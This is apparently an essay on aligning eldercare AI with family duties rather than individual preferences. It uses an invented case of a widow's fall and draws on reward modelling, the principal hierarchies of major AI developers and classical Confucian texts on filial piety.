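# Aligning Eldercare AI with Family Roles and Duties Instead of Individual Preferences

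## Whom a care machine serves when a family shares it

A care agent is an AI system that helps look after an old person and can act or pass on information. It may be a companion robot, a voice device, a monitoring service or a chatbot. Developers usually build AI systems to do what the user wants, and judge them by how well they satisfy the user's preferences. This is more complicated in a family, where a parent, the children who worry and often pay, and the paid carers who visit may all rely on the same machine but want different things from it.

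In an invented case, a widow of 81 with mild memory loss lives alone with a companion device. Her daughter, who lives in another city, chose the device and pays for it. A son lives nearby and rarely calls. One night the widow falls. She is unhurt and asks the device to tell no one. In the morning the daughter asks the device how the night went.

Nobody in this family is behaving badly, though the son could perhaps do more. The mother may dread a fuss or a nursing home. The daughter presumably bought the device because she cannot drop in. But the device cannot give both of them what they asked for.

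### What care agents do today

Machines similar to the widow's are already used in ordinary homes. One is Hyodol, a soft doll shaped like a small child, from a South Korean startup of the same name (*hyo* is Korean for filial piety). Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) describes one user, Bang Chun-ja, who is 78 and lives alone. The doll greets her when she comes home, sings to her, and reminds her about meals and medication. It talks using ChatGPT and scripts that the company's head wrote after interviewing old people. If the user consents beforehand, certain recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain go to welfare workers.

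Bang has an adult daughter, who lives far away and has health problems of her own, but the municipality supplied the doll. The Korean journalist 구 (2026), in *7살 손주 ‘효돌이’로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통*, counted 185 local governments that supply it. So the payer may be neither parent nor child, and an official may receive the data.

In China, the visible uses are more often in institutions. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes robots in a Shenzhen nursing home reciting poetry, leading tai chi, playing chess, folding clothes and listening to residents' stories. Much of this account comes from the home's management and a manufacturer, and an analyst interviewed for the paper said large-scale practical use is still developing.

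Aging populations explain the demand for such machines. People aged 65 or over made up a record 29.6% of Japan's population in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Proportion of people aged 65 or older in Japan hits record high* (2026). Xinhua's *S. Korea's elderly population reaches 21.6 pct amid rapid population aging* (2026) puts South Korea's share at 21.6% and, closer to the widow's situation, reports that 38.0% of households headed by older people contain one person. China counts from 60 instead of 65, and by that measure Li and colleagues put the share at 23%, or more than 320 million people.

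Carers are scarce as well. Japan had about 2.13 million care workers in 2024, and its prefectures estimate that they need 2.40 million in fiscal 2026 and 2.72 million in 2040, according to a health ministry briefing, 厚生労働省's *介護人材確保に向けた処遇改善等* (2026). In June 2026 care work had 3.76 openings per applicant, against 1.01 for all jobs. The shortage is worst in home-visit care, the service that someone like the widow would use, where 82.9% of providers with home-visit carers said they had too few. The welfare newspaper 福祉新聞's *介護・障害福祉の生産性向上が重要 厚労白書で2040年を展望* (2026) reported that the ministry's 2026 white paper stresses AI and other technology as a way to raise productivity. Governments and families will therefore probably keep buying care agents whether or not anyone has settled whom they are for.

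### Preferences, principals and "the user"

Preference-based alignment means making an AI system do what a person, or a weighted group of people, prefers. In a common form of training, people pick which of two answers they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind of answer they picked. Once the system is in use, the instructions of whoever is talking to it determine much of the rest of its behaviour.

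Research on older people and AI often starts from the same idea. In *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction*, An (2025) wants agents to fit older adults' own preferences about how much a machine should do unasked. In the studies An reviews, many older people wanted an agent that waits for them to speak first. Some liked reminders to exercise but insisted on being able to turn them off. They also wanted to be able to switch off the whole system and oversee what it shares about them. One participant said, "I'd like agents to tell whoever that I'm a happy person." The widow's request to keep quiet about the fall is similar, since she also wants some say in how others see her.

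An's review divides autonomy into four dimensions. Three concern the old person's own decisions, goals and control over the machine, and An found studies on each. The fourth, where the widow's case belongs, concerns how an old person fits an agent responsibly into a life shared with others. An found no study of conversational agents for older adults' health that explicitly dealt with this fourth dimension.

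When an AI system serves more than one person, its designer has to specify whose instructions or interests it should act on. Those people are its principals. The term comes from the law of agency, where an estate agent acts for the seller and owes fewer duties to the buyer. With most consumer software, the same person types the request, pays the bill and lives with the result, so "the user" is usually a precise enough term.

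In the widow's home, "user" could mean different people. If the user is whoever is speaking, the device has two users, the widow at night and her daughter in the morning, and their instructions are incompatible. If the user is whoever pays, it is always the daughter, and the widow's request has roughly the standing of a guest's. If the user is the person the device looks after, it is always the widow, and the daughter has bought a machine that may keep things from her. The candidates would be different for Bang's doll, where a municipality pays and a welfare worker receives the data. The son is not a user under any of these definitions, which seems odd, since he is the one who could be at the door in ten minutes.

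One solution is for the designer to score each possible action by how much each person would like it, multiply each score by a weight for that person, and pick the action with the highest total. This at least takes everyone into account, but the designer still has to find the weights, and the mother's and daughter's wishes about the fall don't show what those weights should be.

### Roles, filial piety and capacity

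The alternative examined here starts from the relationships among these people. A role obligation is a duty someone has because of a position they hold, such as daughter, parent or nurse. A night nurse must check on patients even when she does not feel like it, and her duty ends when she leaves the job. A daughter's duties, if she has any, are more puzzling, because she did not choose her role and cannot leave it in the same way. Role ethics is the view that roles and relationships like these mainly determine what a person ought to do.

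Filial piety is the best-known set of such duties. The term (Chinese *xiao*, Korean *hyo*) covers the respect, care and support that children owe their parents. One form demands obedience to parents because of their rank, and outsiders tend to think of this one. Another rests on gratitude and affection. If the daughter owes obedience, she should perhaps accept her mother's wish for silence about the fall and stop asking, but if she owes care, she has a reason to find out. So filial piety alone is not enough to show that the device should favor the daughter, and anyone who wants to build on it has to say which form they mean.

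Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision, so someone may be unable to follow the sale of a flat and still be able to say who should hear about a fall. The widow's mild memory loss therefore does not show that she lacks capacity, and her age certainly doesn't. Her memory could still matter, because if she has forgotten the fall by morning, she cannot reconsider her request, and the device may hold the only record of it.

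Dementia is common enough that designers cannot treat it as an exception. In 2024, 10.5% of older South Koreans, or about 1.04 million people, had dementia (Yoo, 2026, *S. Korean seniors experience higher life satisfaction despite health, safety challenges*). A device bought for a parent with full mental capacity may still be in the house after the parent loses that capacity.

### Deciding, knowing and owing care

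Arguments about cases like this one often run three questions together: who may decide, who is entitled to know, and who owes care.

Deciding covers matters such as whether the widow sees a doctor or moves house, and whether the device listens at night. While she has capacity, a preference-based view gives these decisions to her. She can also keep a decision while someone else carries it out, so she still has the right to choose her clinic even if she needs help getting there. An cites work on relational autonomy that holds that a person still acts autonomously through those who carry out her choice.

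Knowing is about who has a claim to be told that the widow fell. It is separate from deciding, though people easily confuse the two because whether to tell is itself a decision, and it seems to be the widow's. Her authority over her own medical care does not obviously include authority over everything her daughter may learn, because many facts in a family belong to more than one person. A right to know also gives the daughter no right to decide. She could learn of the fall, worry about it, and still have no right to move her mother into a home.

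Owing care means having to do something, such as ring, visit, fit a handrail or pay. This duty can be quite separate from deciding and knowing. The son decides nothing and knows nothing, yet he may owe his mother as much as his sister does. The daughter's payments may discharge part of what she owes, but they do not obviously entitle her to information, and they certainly don't cancel her brother's share of the duty.

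Quite a few bad arguments answer one of these questions and treat the answer as settling another. Someone who says "She has capacity, so nobody may hear of it" is treating her right to decide as if it settled who may know. Someone who says "I pay for it, so I should see what it records" is treating a contribution to care as a claim to information. But owing someone care is a strong reason to be told some things, because a person can hardly carry out a duty of care without knowing that there is something to do. If the daughter must see to her mother's safety, she seems to need at least the facts that bear on it.

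How much this supports depends on how serious an unhurt fall is. Yoo reports that deaths from falls among South Koreans aged 80 or over rose from 31.0 to 40.8 per 100,000 between 2010 and 2025. The later figure is about one death a year for every 2,450 people of that age. The rate includes people who never fall, so the risk is presumably higher for a woman who has just fallen alone at night. That makes the daughter's interest reasonable, but it doesn't come close to justifying a full transcript of her mother's nights. A duty to keep her mother safe doesn't give the daughter a right to know whether her mother was crying.

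Silence can also reveal the secret. If the device gives the daughter a cheerful summary every morning and then one morning declines to answer, she will guess that something happened, and may well imagine something worse than the truth. Telling her that the night was fine would keep the secret, but it would be a lie. The right response depends on duties that the thesis does not yet specify.

### The thesis and two ways it could fail

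The thesis is that a care agent serving a family should follow the duties that parents, children and paid carers owe each other, and not simply maximise the preferences of any one of them or of the whole group. Its defenders can cite role ethics, especially Confucian role ethics, to argue that these duties are real, and elder care in East Asia to argue that many families already live by them.

The philosophy may be wrong. Family duties may just be an older name for preferences, such as the daughter's wish to be a good daughter and the mother's wish to have one. A good enough account of preferences would then capture them, and the thesis would add nothing. Or the duties may be real but unfair, for instance because they load the work onto daughters, and a machine that enforced them would carry out an injustice more efficiently. Or they may bind people but give no guidance to a device, because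 it isn't a member of the family.

The thesis may also be wrong about East Asian norms, and the most recent figures are some evidence against it. *More older Koreans cover own living costs as support from children declines* (Jun, 2026) reports that only 13.1% of older South Koreans relied on children or relatives for their living costs in 2024, while 74.7% covered the costs themselves or through a spouse, up 16.2 percentage points in a decade. But these figures measure who pays, not what Koreans believe children ought to do, and pensions grew over much of the same period. Yoo puts the average monthly payment at 423,000 won in 2016 and 737,000 won in 2024. A son whose mother has a pension may send her less money and still think he owes her just as many visits.

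Either failure can occur without the other. If people still hold the norms but the philosophy is mistaken, a designer might still respect family duties as a local custom that customers expect, like the local language, but could not say that families elsewhere ought to want the same. If the philosophy is sound but people have abandoned the norms, a duty-based device would hold a family to standards its members no longer accept, and the widow and her daughter could both reasonably object.

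## Whether individual preferences can account for family duties

If a daughter's duty to her mother is really a preference that one or both of them hold, the designer of the widow's device doesn't need a theory of duty. The designer can measure what everyone wants, including what they want for each other, and build the device to provide it.

### How preferences became the target

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train models on people's choices between pairs of answers because nobody can write a rule that separates good answers from bad ones for every request.

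Call the person choosing the annotator, and the two answers *a* and *b*. A separate model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a single number *r*, its reward. The Bradley–Terry formula connects these numbers to the annotator's choices:

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

P is the probability that the annotator picks *a*. It is 50% if the two rewards are equal, about 73% if *a*'s reward is one point higher, and about 88% if it is two points higher. The developer adjusts the reward model to give the annotators' actual choices the highest possible probability, then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards.

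*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that this formula is a special case of Boltzmann rationality, a model of choice in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of β times its expected utility. When β is zero, people choose at random, and when it is very large, they almost always choose the best option. With two options and β = 1, the model gives the formula above. The method therefore assumes that annotators are trying, imperfectly, to maximise some hidden quantity, and that a single number can represent it.

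This assumption matters for a case like the widow's. Suppose 1,000 annotators read about her fall and choose between a device that tells the daughter and one that keeps quiet. If 600 choose telling, the gap in reward is ln(600/400), or about 0.41. If they split evenly, the gap is zero and the two actions get equal reward. That even split could mean that the annotators don't care which action the device takes, or that all 1,000 feel certain but half are thinking as worried children and half as parents who dread a fuss.

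A single reward also accounts poorly for the past. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the usual kind of reward function scores one moment at a time, so it can't easily express a wish to keep a promise unless the designer builds the relevant history into each moment. If the device told the widow at night that it would keep quiet, that should still matter in the morning. Gratitude to a parent depends on a much longer history, most of which no device has recorded.

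### The assistant's role and the daughter's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the trouble starts earlier, with the idea that preferences are basic. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reasons. People construct their rankings from reasons and values, such as honesty or health. In the paper's model, a person evaluates the options under each value separately, weighs the values against each other where she can, and then decides. The widow might judge that telling her daughter would be bad for her privacy but good for honesty between them, and find that she has no common scale for the two. Combining these judgments into a single reward would require inventing a scale.

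People also form their preferences under the influence of the norms and wishes of those around them. Sometimes this influence is part of the preference itself, as with a parent's concern for a child's well-being. Some of these norms are oppressive, and a theory that only describes how to satisfy preferences cannot determine which preferences a person ought to have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore conclude that developers should align an AI system with standards appropriate to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

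They suggest that these standards for a general assistant include admitting uncertainty about what someone wants and helping with hard choices without pretending to know the best option. A good assistant also considers the values behind a request and respects other people enough to refuse to harm them.

This supports the thesis about family duties less than it may seem to, because the role in question is the assistant's, not the daughter's. A good secretary knows not to read her employer's letters aloud, but she can't learn from her job how often he should visit his mother. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also develop their ideal of a good assistant for an assistant who serves one person, and they say it is far less obvious what it means to assist several people whose values conflict.

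They also partly defend the old training method. Annotators typically judge which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which one they personally want, so their choices are evidence about a standard. If this is right, a developer could ask annotators how a device should treat a mother and daughter who have duties to each other, and fit the answers with the same Bradley–Terry formula. A developer who accepts the thesis about family duties would have to give up preferences as the target, but could still use comparisons as data.

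### What developers ask of their models now

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes how AI models were trained in 2024. It already mentions methods that train models on written principles, and these principles have since become long public documents. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a model critiques and revises its own responses against such a document during training, so that the company doesn't rely solely on human feedback (Fortune, 2026).

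*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) divides the people Claude deals with into principals and everyone else. The principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users who talk to it. Claude should act on their behalf and give weight to their instructions. It should not give other people's instructions the same weight, but it should still consider their interests. When Claude negotiates for one person, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

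Operators get roughly the trust an employee gives a manager, even when they don't explain an instruction. Users get the trust due to an adult member of the public. By default, users have a bit less latitude than operators, but operators can't override some of users' entitlements. Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on "their role in the conversation".

Suppose a company, the operator, builds the widow's device on Claude. When the widow asks for silence at night, she is the user and her daughter is a third party. When the daughter asks her question in the morning, their roles reverse. Claude owes honesty to both, so it can't tell the daughter that the night was fine, but it isn't obvious how much the mother's interest in privacy should count once her daughter is the user. The company could settle this with a standing instruction to report every fall to a family contact. Claude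 would probably comply, because a legitimate business could easily have a reason for such a rule. Someone in product design would then, in effect, be deciding what the daughter may know.

OpenAI's rules also matter because ChatGPT supplies part of the Korean doll Hyodol's conversation. On October 29, 2026, the company revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work. One of the five values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following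 relevant social and professional norms.

*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) lists five levels of authority for the Spec's rules. No instruction in a conversation can override Root rules, which are the top level. Only OpenAI sets System rules, developers can change Developer rules, and users can lift User rules by asking explicitly. Guidelines stop applying whenever the context makes it clear that they should. The value of care covers the user and anyone who appears in the work or relies on it.

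OpenAI's Model Spec requires explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm other people beyond what social norms accept. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets that OpenAI moved this rule from the Root level to the User level, though he finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. If the user can give this permission, a third party's protection depends partly on the user, who may be the person she needs protection from. Other safeguards remain, and Mowshowitz notes that the new text puts more emphasis on Root rules against exposing private personal information. That could help the widow in the morning, when her daughter is asking.

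The reference to social norms might lead a model to take family duties into account where people expect children to look after their parents. But the model would then be treating filial duty as a local custom. OpenAI also does not want models to act on their own theory of what is good for society. It describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, and wants models to follow the chain of command. The aim stated in its *Model Spec* (2025) is still to make useful, safe models aligned with the needs of users and developers.

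One of OpenAI's new examples resembles the widow's case. A user who once asked the model not to let her order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. OpenAI considers it a mistake either to place the order immediately or to refuse. The model should ask whether she wants to make an exception. If the widow agreed to fall reports when her daughter installed the device, the device could ask her the same question at night. This seems like the right way to handle one person whose wishes conflict over time, but it doesn't help much if she answers clearly and her daughter still wants to know.

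Both companies concede that their models may depart from these documents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Finding out how models actually treat users who disagree therefore requires controlled tests.

### Duties as concern for others

A defender of preferences can accept most of this and reply that the critics describe preferences too narrowly. The widow wants silence, but she also wants her daughter to sleep at night, and the daughter wants news without humiliating her mother. Perhaps family duty is just strong, settled concern of this kind. If so, a designer who measures people's concern for each other has already captured the duty.

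Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such preferences interdependent, and there is a simple way to model them. Let u_p be what telling the daughter does for the parent, leaving aside any concern for her daughter, and let u_d be what it does for the daughter, leaving aside any concern for her mother. Silence scores zero for both. Each woman's total then includes a share of the other's:

U_parent = u_p + a·U_daughter

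U_daughter = u_d + b·U_parent

Here *a* is the parent's concern for the daughter and *b* is the daughter's concern for the parent. Substituting the second line into the first gives:

U_parent = (u_p + a·u_d)/(1 − ab)

The product ab has to be below one, or their concern for each other feeds on itself without limit.

Suppose a and b are both 0.5, and the mother loses 2 points to embarrassment and fuss if her daughter learns of the fall, so u_p = −2. If the news is worth 3 points to the daughter, the mother's score for telling is (−2 + 1.5)/0.75 = −0.67, and she prefers silence. If it is worth 5, the score is +0.67, and she prefers that her daughter knows. Her preference changes at 4. The fall is the same in both cases, so her preference depends on how strongly her daughter feels.

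I say "the daughter feels" deliberately, because her concern for her mother, *b*, has no effect on which option her mother prefers.

Weighting the mother's score changes its size but never its sign. Only the daughter's own stake, such as her relief at knowing, can change the sign. But it is odd to describe the daughter as seeking relief when she wants to hear about the fall so that she can get a handrail fitted.

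Still, the model can explain, without appealing to duty, why the widow might change her mind when she learns how worried her daughter has been. In families whose members care about each other and broadly accept what is expected of them, a device that acts on such preferences may do much the same as one that acts on duties.

But it doesn't remove the need to choose between people. When u_d is 3, the daughter's total is (3 − 1)/0.75 = 2.67 while her mother's is −0.67, so they still disagree. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it considers the welfare of everyone affected. A device that served only the daughter could be directly aligned with her and still treat her mother badly. To serve both, the designer needs a way to combine their scores.

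The standard argument for a weighted sum comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here Uᵢ(x) is person i's utility from outcome x, and wᵢ is that person's weight, which is the same for every outcome. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present it, the theorem assumes that each person and the AI system has preferences consistent enough for a utility function to represent. It also assumes that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does, and that everyone has the same beliefs about what is likely to happen. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the ground that someone who didn't know which of these people they would be should give each an equal chance.

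The widow's family may well not meet these conditions. She and her daughter might disagree mainly about how dangerous a fall is, in which case they don't share beliefs. The widow may also be unable to rank her independence against her safety. The theorem gives no reason to think that a point on her scale is worth the same as a point on her daughter's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that any such comparison needs a further moral justification.

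Even if all of that worked, the designer would have to decide which utilities to add up. With the totals above, telling scores higher unless the mother's weight is more than four times her daughter's. But the theorem applies most naturally to people's own welfare, leaving out their concern for others. The scores for telling are then −2 for the mother and 3 for her daughter, so not telling scores higher once the mother's weight is more than one and a half times her daughter's.

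Leaving concern for others out of the sum removes what the defender of preferences relied on to capture family duty, but including it makes people count for more when others love them. Suppose the widow gives her son's welfare half the weight of her own, and he doesn't care about hers at all. If u_p is her own welfare and u_s is his, her total is u_p + 0.5u_s and his is just u_s. Weighted equally, these add up to u_p + 1.5u_s. His welfare counts 1.5 times as much as hers because she loves him and he doesn't love her back, which seems close to the opposite of what a son owes his mother. A designer could correct this by giving the mother a larger weight, but choosing that weight would require a view about what sons owe their mothers.

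### Where concern and duty come apart

Suppose nobody in the family wants the son to visit. He finds visits dull, his mother has got used to evenings alone, and his sister wants to avoid the argument that follows whenever she raises the subject. Many people would say he still ought to go, but the interdependent model can't produce that conclusion. If a visit scores below zero for each of them separately, adding their concern for each other leaves every total below zero, whatever positive weights are used. Harsanyi's unanimity condition even requires the system to prefer that he stay at home.

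The natural reply is to appeal to idealised preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more and thought harder. This helps in many real cases. The son may not know how frail his mother has become. She may have stopped wanting visits because she stopped expecting them, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people's preferences adapt to what is available. But the son might know all the relevant facts, think it over and still prefer to stay at home. The preference theorist can say that he has no duty, but that is the point in dispute. If the theorist instead says that he hasn't reflected properly, the duty is being used to decide what counts as proper reflection.

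She has a better answer, which is that a duty owed to the mother is the mother's to waive. I find

 my own company quite enough, the widow might tell her son, and if she means it, he is probably free to stay at home. If she has only given up hoping, he probably isn't. A device that records her stated preference can't tell these apart, so this objection succeeds against stated preferences and only partly against idealised ones.

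Idealised preferences are also risky for a device to act on, because it has to predict them. In a passage of the new Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to help people reflect, but not to treat a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has made. By that standard, the device could remind the widow that her daughter worries and ask whether to mention the fall, but it couldn't tell the daughter just because it predicted that a wiser version of her mother would agree.

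Another problem is that the formula gives the same answer for the daughter and for a neighbour who is just as fond of the widow and just as worried, if their numbers are the same. Yet the widow has a fair complaint if her daughter hears about the fall and does nothing, whereas a neighbour who does nothing has only been less kind than she could have been. The son also owes his mother more than this neighbour does, even though he cares less.

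Preferences about norms partly explain the difference. The widow may want family to hear things first, and mind the neighbour knowing much more than her daughter knowing. If telling the neighbour is a loss of 4 to her instead of 2, it scores (−4 + 2.5)/0.75 = −2 even when the neighbour's stake is 5, while telling the equally worried daughter still scores +0.67. But some widows trust a neighbour more than their children. This explanation then implies that the neighbour should hear first, which may well be correct, since who knows about a fall seems to be largely up to the person who fell. It works much less well for who owes care, because the widow can't transfer her son's duty to the neighbour by liking the neighbour more.

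Strength of feeling is also a poor basis for deciding who gets the news. The device would tell an anxious daughter whose stake is 5 but not a calm one whose stake is 3, even though both owe their mother the same and could do the same for her. A daughter who understood how the device worked would have a reason to exaggerate her distress.

Better information would reduce the difference. If the anxious daughter believes that most falls are fatal, the real figures might bring her from 5 down to 3. But two equally well-informed daughters can still differ in temperament. Weeks of lost sleep are a real harm, and a kind mother would take that into account. This is a reason for her to be generous, but it doesn't give the more anxious daughter a stronger claim to be told.

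### Norms as agreements

The most promising reply is to ask what rules the people affected could agree on, instead of adding up their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour this approach, with different norms for different AI systems. In their example, most users might enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could have a veto because they could reasonably reject a rule that ignored their claims.

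The widow's family could agree on rules before anything goes wrong. For example, the device might report any fall to the daughter by the next morning, never pass on conversations, and tell the widow whenever it sends a report. The rules would apply even on a night when nobody wanted them to. The daughter would be a party to the agreement, but the neighbour would not be unless the family invited her. Nobody would gain by sounding more upset. This handles all the difficult cases about information better than any adjustment to the formula. But it is no longer much of a defence of preferences as the target, because the device follows the agreement, while the family's preferences help to explain why they made it.

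Agreement has little moral weight unless people are free to refuse, and a mother who fears a nursing home may accept whatever the daughter who pays for her care proposes. Her son might refuse to take part at all, and if agreement were the only source of family duties, he would then owe nothing.

When a son has not agreed to care for his parent, the usual response is to ask what he would agree to if he were reasonable. But calling him unreasonable for refusing ever to visit already requires some idea of what sons owe. Agreements therefore seem well suited to settling which falls the AI should report, by what hour and to whom, but badly suited to explaining why a son has duties he never agreed to. Anyone who thinks he has such duties needs an account of duty that doesn't begin with choice, and Confucian role ethics is one attempt to provide it.

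## What role ethics says parents and children owe each other

Early Confucian writers assumed that a son has duties he never agreed to. They argued about what those duties were, especially what he should do when a parent is wrong. The widow's family has a small version of that problem, since she wants nobody to hear about her fall and her daughter may have good reason to object.

The oldest of the main texts is the *Analects*, a collection of sayings and conversations of Confucius (551–479 BCE). Many people wrote it over several centuries, according to the notes in Eno's translation, *The Analects of Confucius* (2015), and some passages are in tension with others. Eno also notes that its remarks on filial piety concern sons. Applying them to daughters revises the text, though few Confucians today would probably object.

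### Respect as well as food

In *Analects* 2.7 Confucius complains that people now call it filial just to take care of one's parents. People also take care of hounds and horses, he says, and without respect he sees no difference. In 2.8 he adds that the hard part of being filial is the expression on the son's face, not the chores. The *Xunzi*, a book named after a third-century BCE philosopher, has a similar case in the chapter that the Chinese Text Project calls *Way of the Son*. A man works his fields from early morning until late at night to feed his parents, yet nobody calls him filial. Confucius suspects that he is disrespectful in manner or speech.

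Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BCE, tells a story in *Li Lou I* (Chinese Text Project edition) about Zengzi, a disciple of Confucius, who always served his father wine and meat. When Zengzi cleared the table, he asked who should have the leftovers, and if his father asked whether there was anything left, he said there was. Years later, Zengzi's son served him the same food but didn't ask about the leftovers, and said there were none because he meant to serve them again. Mencius concludes that Zengzi's son fed his father's mouth and body, while Zengzi fed his father's will.

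The old man evidently liked having something to give away. A defender of preferences could fairly cite Zengzi in support, since he did what his father wanted and the thriftier grandson didn't. But the story is about what a son owes, because a neighbour who brought the old man dinner and took the leftovers home wouldn't have wronged him.

Two sayings bear on what a child should know. A son must know his parents' ages, which are a source of both happiness and fear (4.21). While they are alive he should not travel far, and when he does travel he should have a set destination (4.19). The widow's daughter lives in another city, as many adult children do, so she has broken the first half of the second rule. The sayings still make it a child's duty to keep track of how a parent is ageing. The daughter therefore has a duty to ask, though that doesn't by itself entitle her to an answer.

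### When a parent is wrong

When a nobleman called Meng Yizi asked Confucius about filial piety, Confucius replied, "Never disobey" (2.5). He later explained, apparently only to the disciple driving his chariot, that he meant serving one's parents, burying them and sacrificing to them according to *li*, the ceremonial and customary forms that Confucians saw as the mark of civilised life. So the obedience he had in mind seems to be obedience to *li*, which binds parents as well as sons.

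*Analects* 4.18 is about remonstrance, the duty to tell a parent, respectfully and repeatedly, that they are wrong. In Eno's translation, if the parents won't listen, the son stays respectful, does not disobey, and works for them without complaint. But the Chinese verb translated as "disobey" has no object, so it is unclear what the son must not go against. In *What Confucian Ethics Can Teach Us About Designing Caregiving Robots*, Elder reports the philosopher Yong Huang's reading that the son must not go against his own purpose, so he stays respectful and keeps urging. Both readings require the son to speak up, but they differ on whether he must stop if his parents won't listen.

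The *Classic of Filial Piety*, a short dialogue between Confucius and Zengzi, is much more insistent that a son must object when his father is about to do wrong. In chapter 15, which the Chinese Text Project titles *Filial Piety in Relation to Reproof and Remonstrance*, Zengzi asks whether simply obeying one's father counts as filial. "What words are these!" Confucius answers. He says that a king who governed badly could still keep his kingdom if he had seven ministers willing to argue with him. A prince needed five such ministers and the head of a great house three, and a father with one such son would not sink into wrongdoing. Confucius justifies the son's duty by the father's own good and doesn't mention the people the father might have harmed.

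In the *Xunzi*, a filial son must sometimes disobey his parents, not just argue with them. He does not follow an order if obeying would endanger his parents and disobeying would keep them safe, or if obeying would disgrace them or make them live like beasts. The chapter calls filial piety at home a minor virtue and following what is right instead of one's father a great one. But a son who could properly obey and chooses not to is not behaving as a son.

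The widow's request isn't wicked, so chapter 15 of the *Classic* hardly applies to it, but the *Xunzi*'s first exception might. Silence about one fall that left her unhurt puts her in little danger, but silence about a third fall in a week would put her in more. Whether a duty-based view favours telling the daughter therefore depends on the risk to the widow.

Mencius opposes reproof within the family. Asked why a gentleman does not teach his own son, he replies that a teacher has to correct, that correction leads to anger, and that the son soon notices his father doesn't live up to the lessons. The ancients therefore taught each other's sons. He says reproof alienates father and son, and he thinks nothing is worse than that. His example in *Li Lou II*, also from the Chinese Text Project, is Kuang Zhang, who urged his father to be good and whose father then refused to see him again. Kuang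 Zhang sent away his own wife and son and lived without their care, apparently because he thought it wrong to receive care when he could no longer give it to his father. The whole country called him unfilial. Mencius denied the charge and stayed on good terms with him, but still thought that such urging belonged between friends and badly damaged the affection between father and son.

So one text requires a son to remonstrate and another warns him against it. Zhu Xi, who edited the *Mencius* in the twelfth century, quotes a commentator who tried to reconcile them by saying that a son owes his father an objection to a particular wrong but should avoid demanding that he become a better man. This distinction is sensible. The daughter could tell her mother once, kindly, that she would have liked to hear about the fall, without campaigning to make her more open. But it doesn't remove every conflict.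 The *Analects* tells a son not to complain, while a later passage of the *Mencius* (Chinese Notes' edition, *Mencius 孟子*) says that failing to complain of a parent's great fault is itself unfilial, because it increases the distance between them. Elder quotes a passage from the *Book of Rites* in which a son keeps remonstrating without complaint even while his parents whip him, but also quotes Huang's report that Confucius disapproved of Zengzi for letting his father beat him.

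The most notorious passage is 13.18, in which the Lord of She boasts of a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that in his district fathers cover up for their sons and sons for their fathers, and that uprightness lies in this. Eno notes that other early texts praise the man who testified. According to Elder, Huang thinks Confucius wanted the son to keep his father's trust so that he could correct him in private, while the law took its course without the son's help or obstruction. That reading may be too generous, since the text mentions no correction. On any reading, though, the concealment is from outsiders, so the passage gives the widow's daughter a reason to keep the fall from strangers and officials but doesn't show that the widow should keep it from her daughter.

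### Shun's marriage

Shun, a legendary sage king, was the tradition's model son, though his parents treated him cruelly. In *Wan Zhang I*, from the same Chinese Text Project edition, a disciple reminds Mencius that they sent Shun up to repair a granary, then someone removed the ladder and his father set the granary on fire. They also had him dig a well and filled it in, not knowing that he had got out. When the ruler Yao gave Shun his two daughters in marriage, Shun accepted without telling his parents, although the *Book of Poetry* requires a man to tell them first.

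Mencius defends Shun's decision to marry without telling his parents in two ways. The first is that having no descendants is the most unfilial thing of all, so good judges treat the marriage as if Shun had told his parents. The second is that his parents would have stopped the marriage, which would have sacrificed the greatest of human relationships and caused resentment. Translators disagree about whose resentment this would have been. In James Legge's nineteenth-century version, it is the parents'. In the version by the philosopher David Wong, whom Elder quotes, it is Shun's, so by keeping quiet he avoided a bitterness that would have spoiled his care for them. Wong's version gives the child's own interests a place in filial duty, since a son who gives up everything for his parents may come to hate them.

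In both versions, the most admired son in the tradition deliberately withholds something that his parents, by custom, have a claim to know, and he is right to do so. So the Confucian duty to inform has exceptions. It isn't obvious that this helps the widow, because Shun's parents had tried to kill him, and she faces no such danger from her daughter, who wants to fit a handrail.

It also runs in the wrong direction, from child to parent, as nearly all these texts do. Confucius does ask fathers to be fathers as well as sons to be sons (12.11), and fathers cover for sons in the sheep case. But the texts contain very little about what an old parent should tell a grown child. The blog post *Confucius on the family as model*, which follows the political theorist Joseph Chan, observes that classical Confucians made reverence for rulers, but not for parents, depend on conduct, and that within the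 family they stressed what the son owes. Anyone who wants duties that run both ways has to add to the classical account.

### Persons as the sum of their roles

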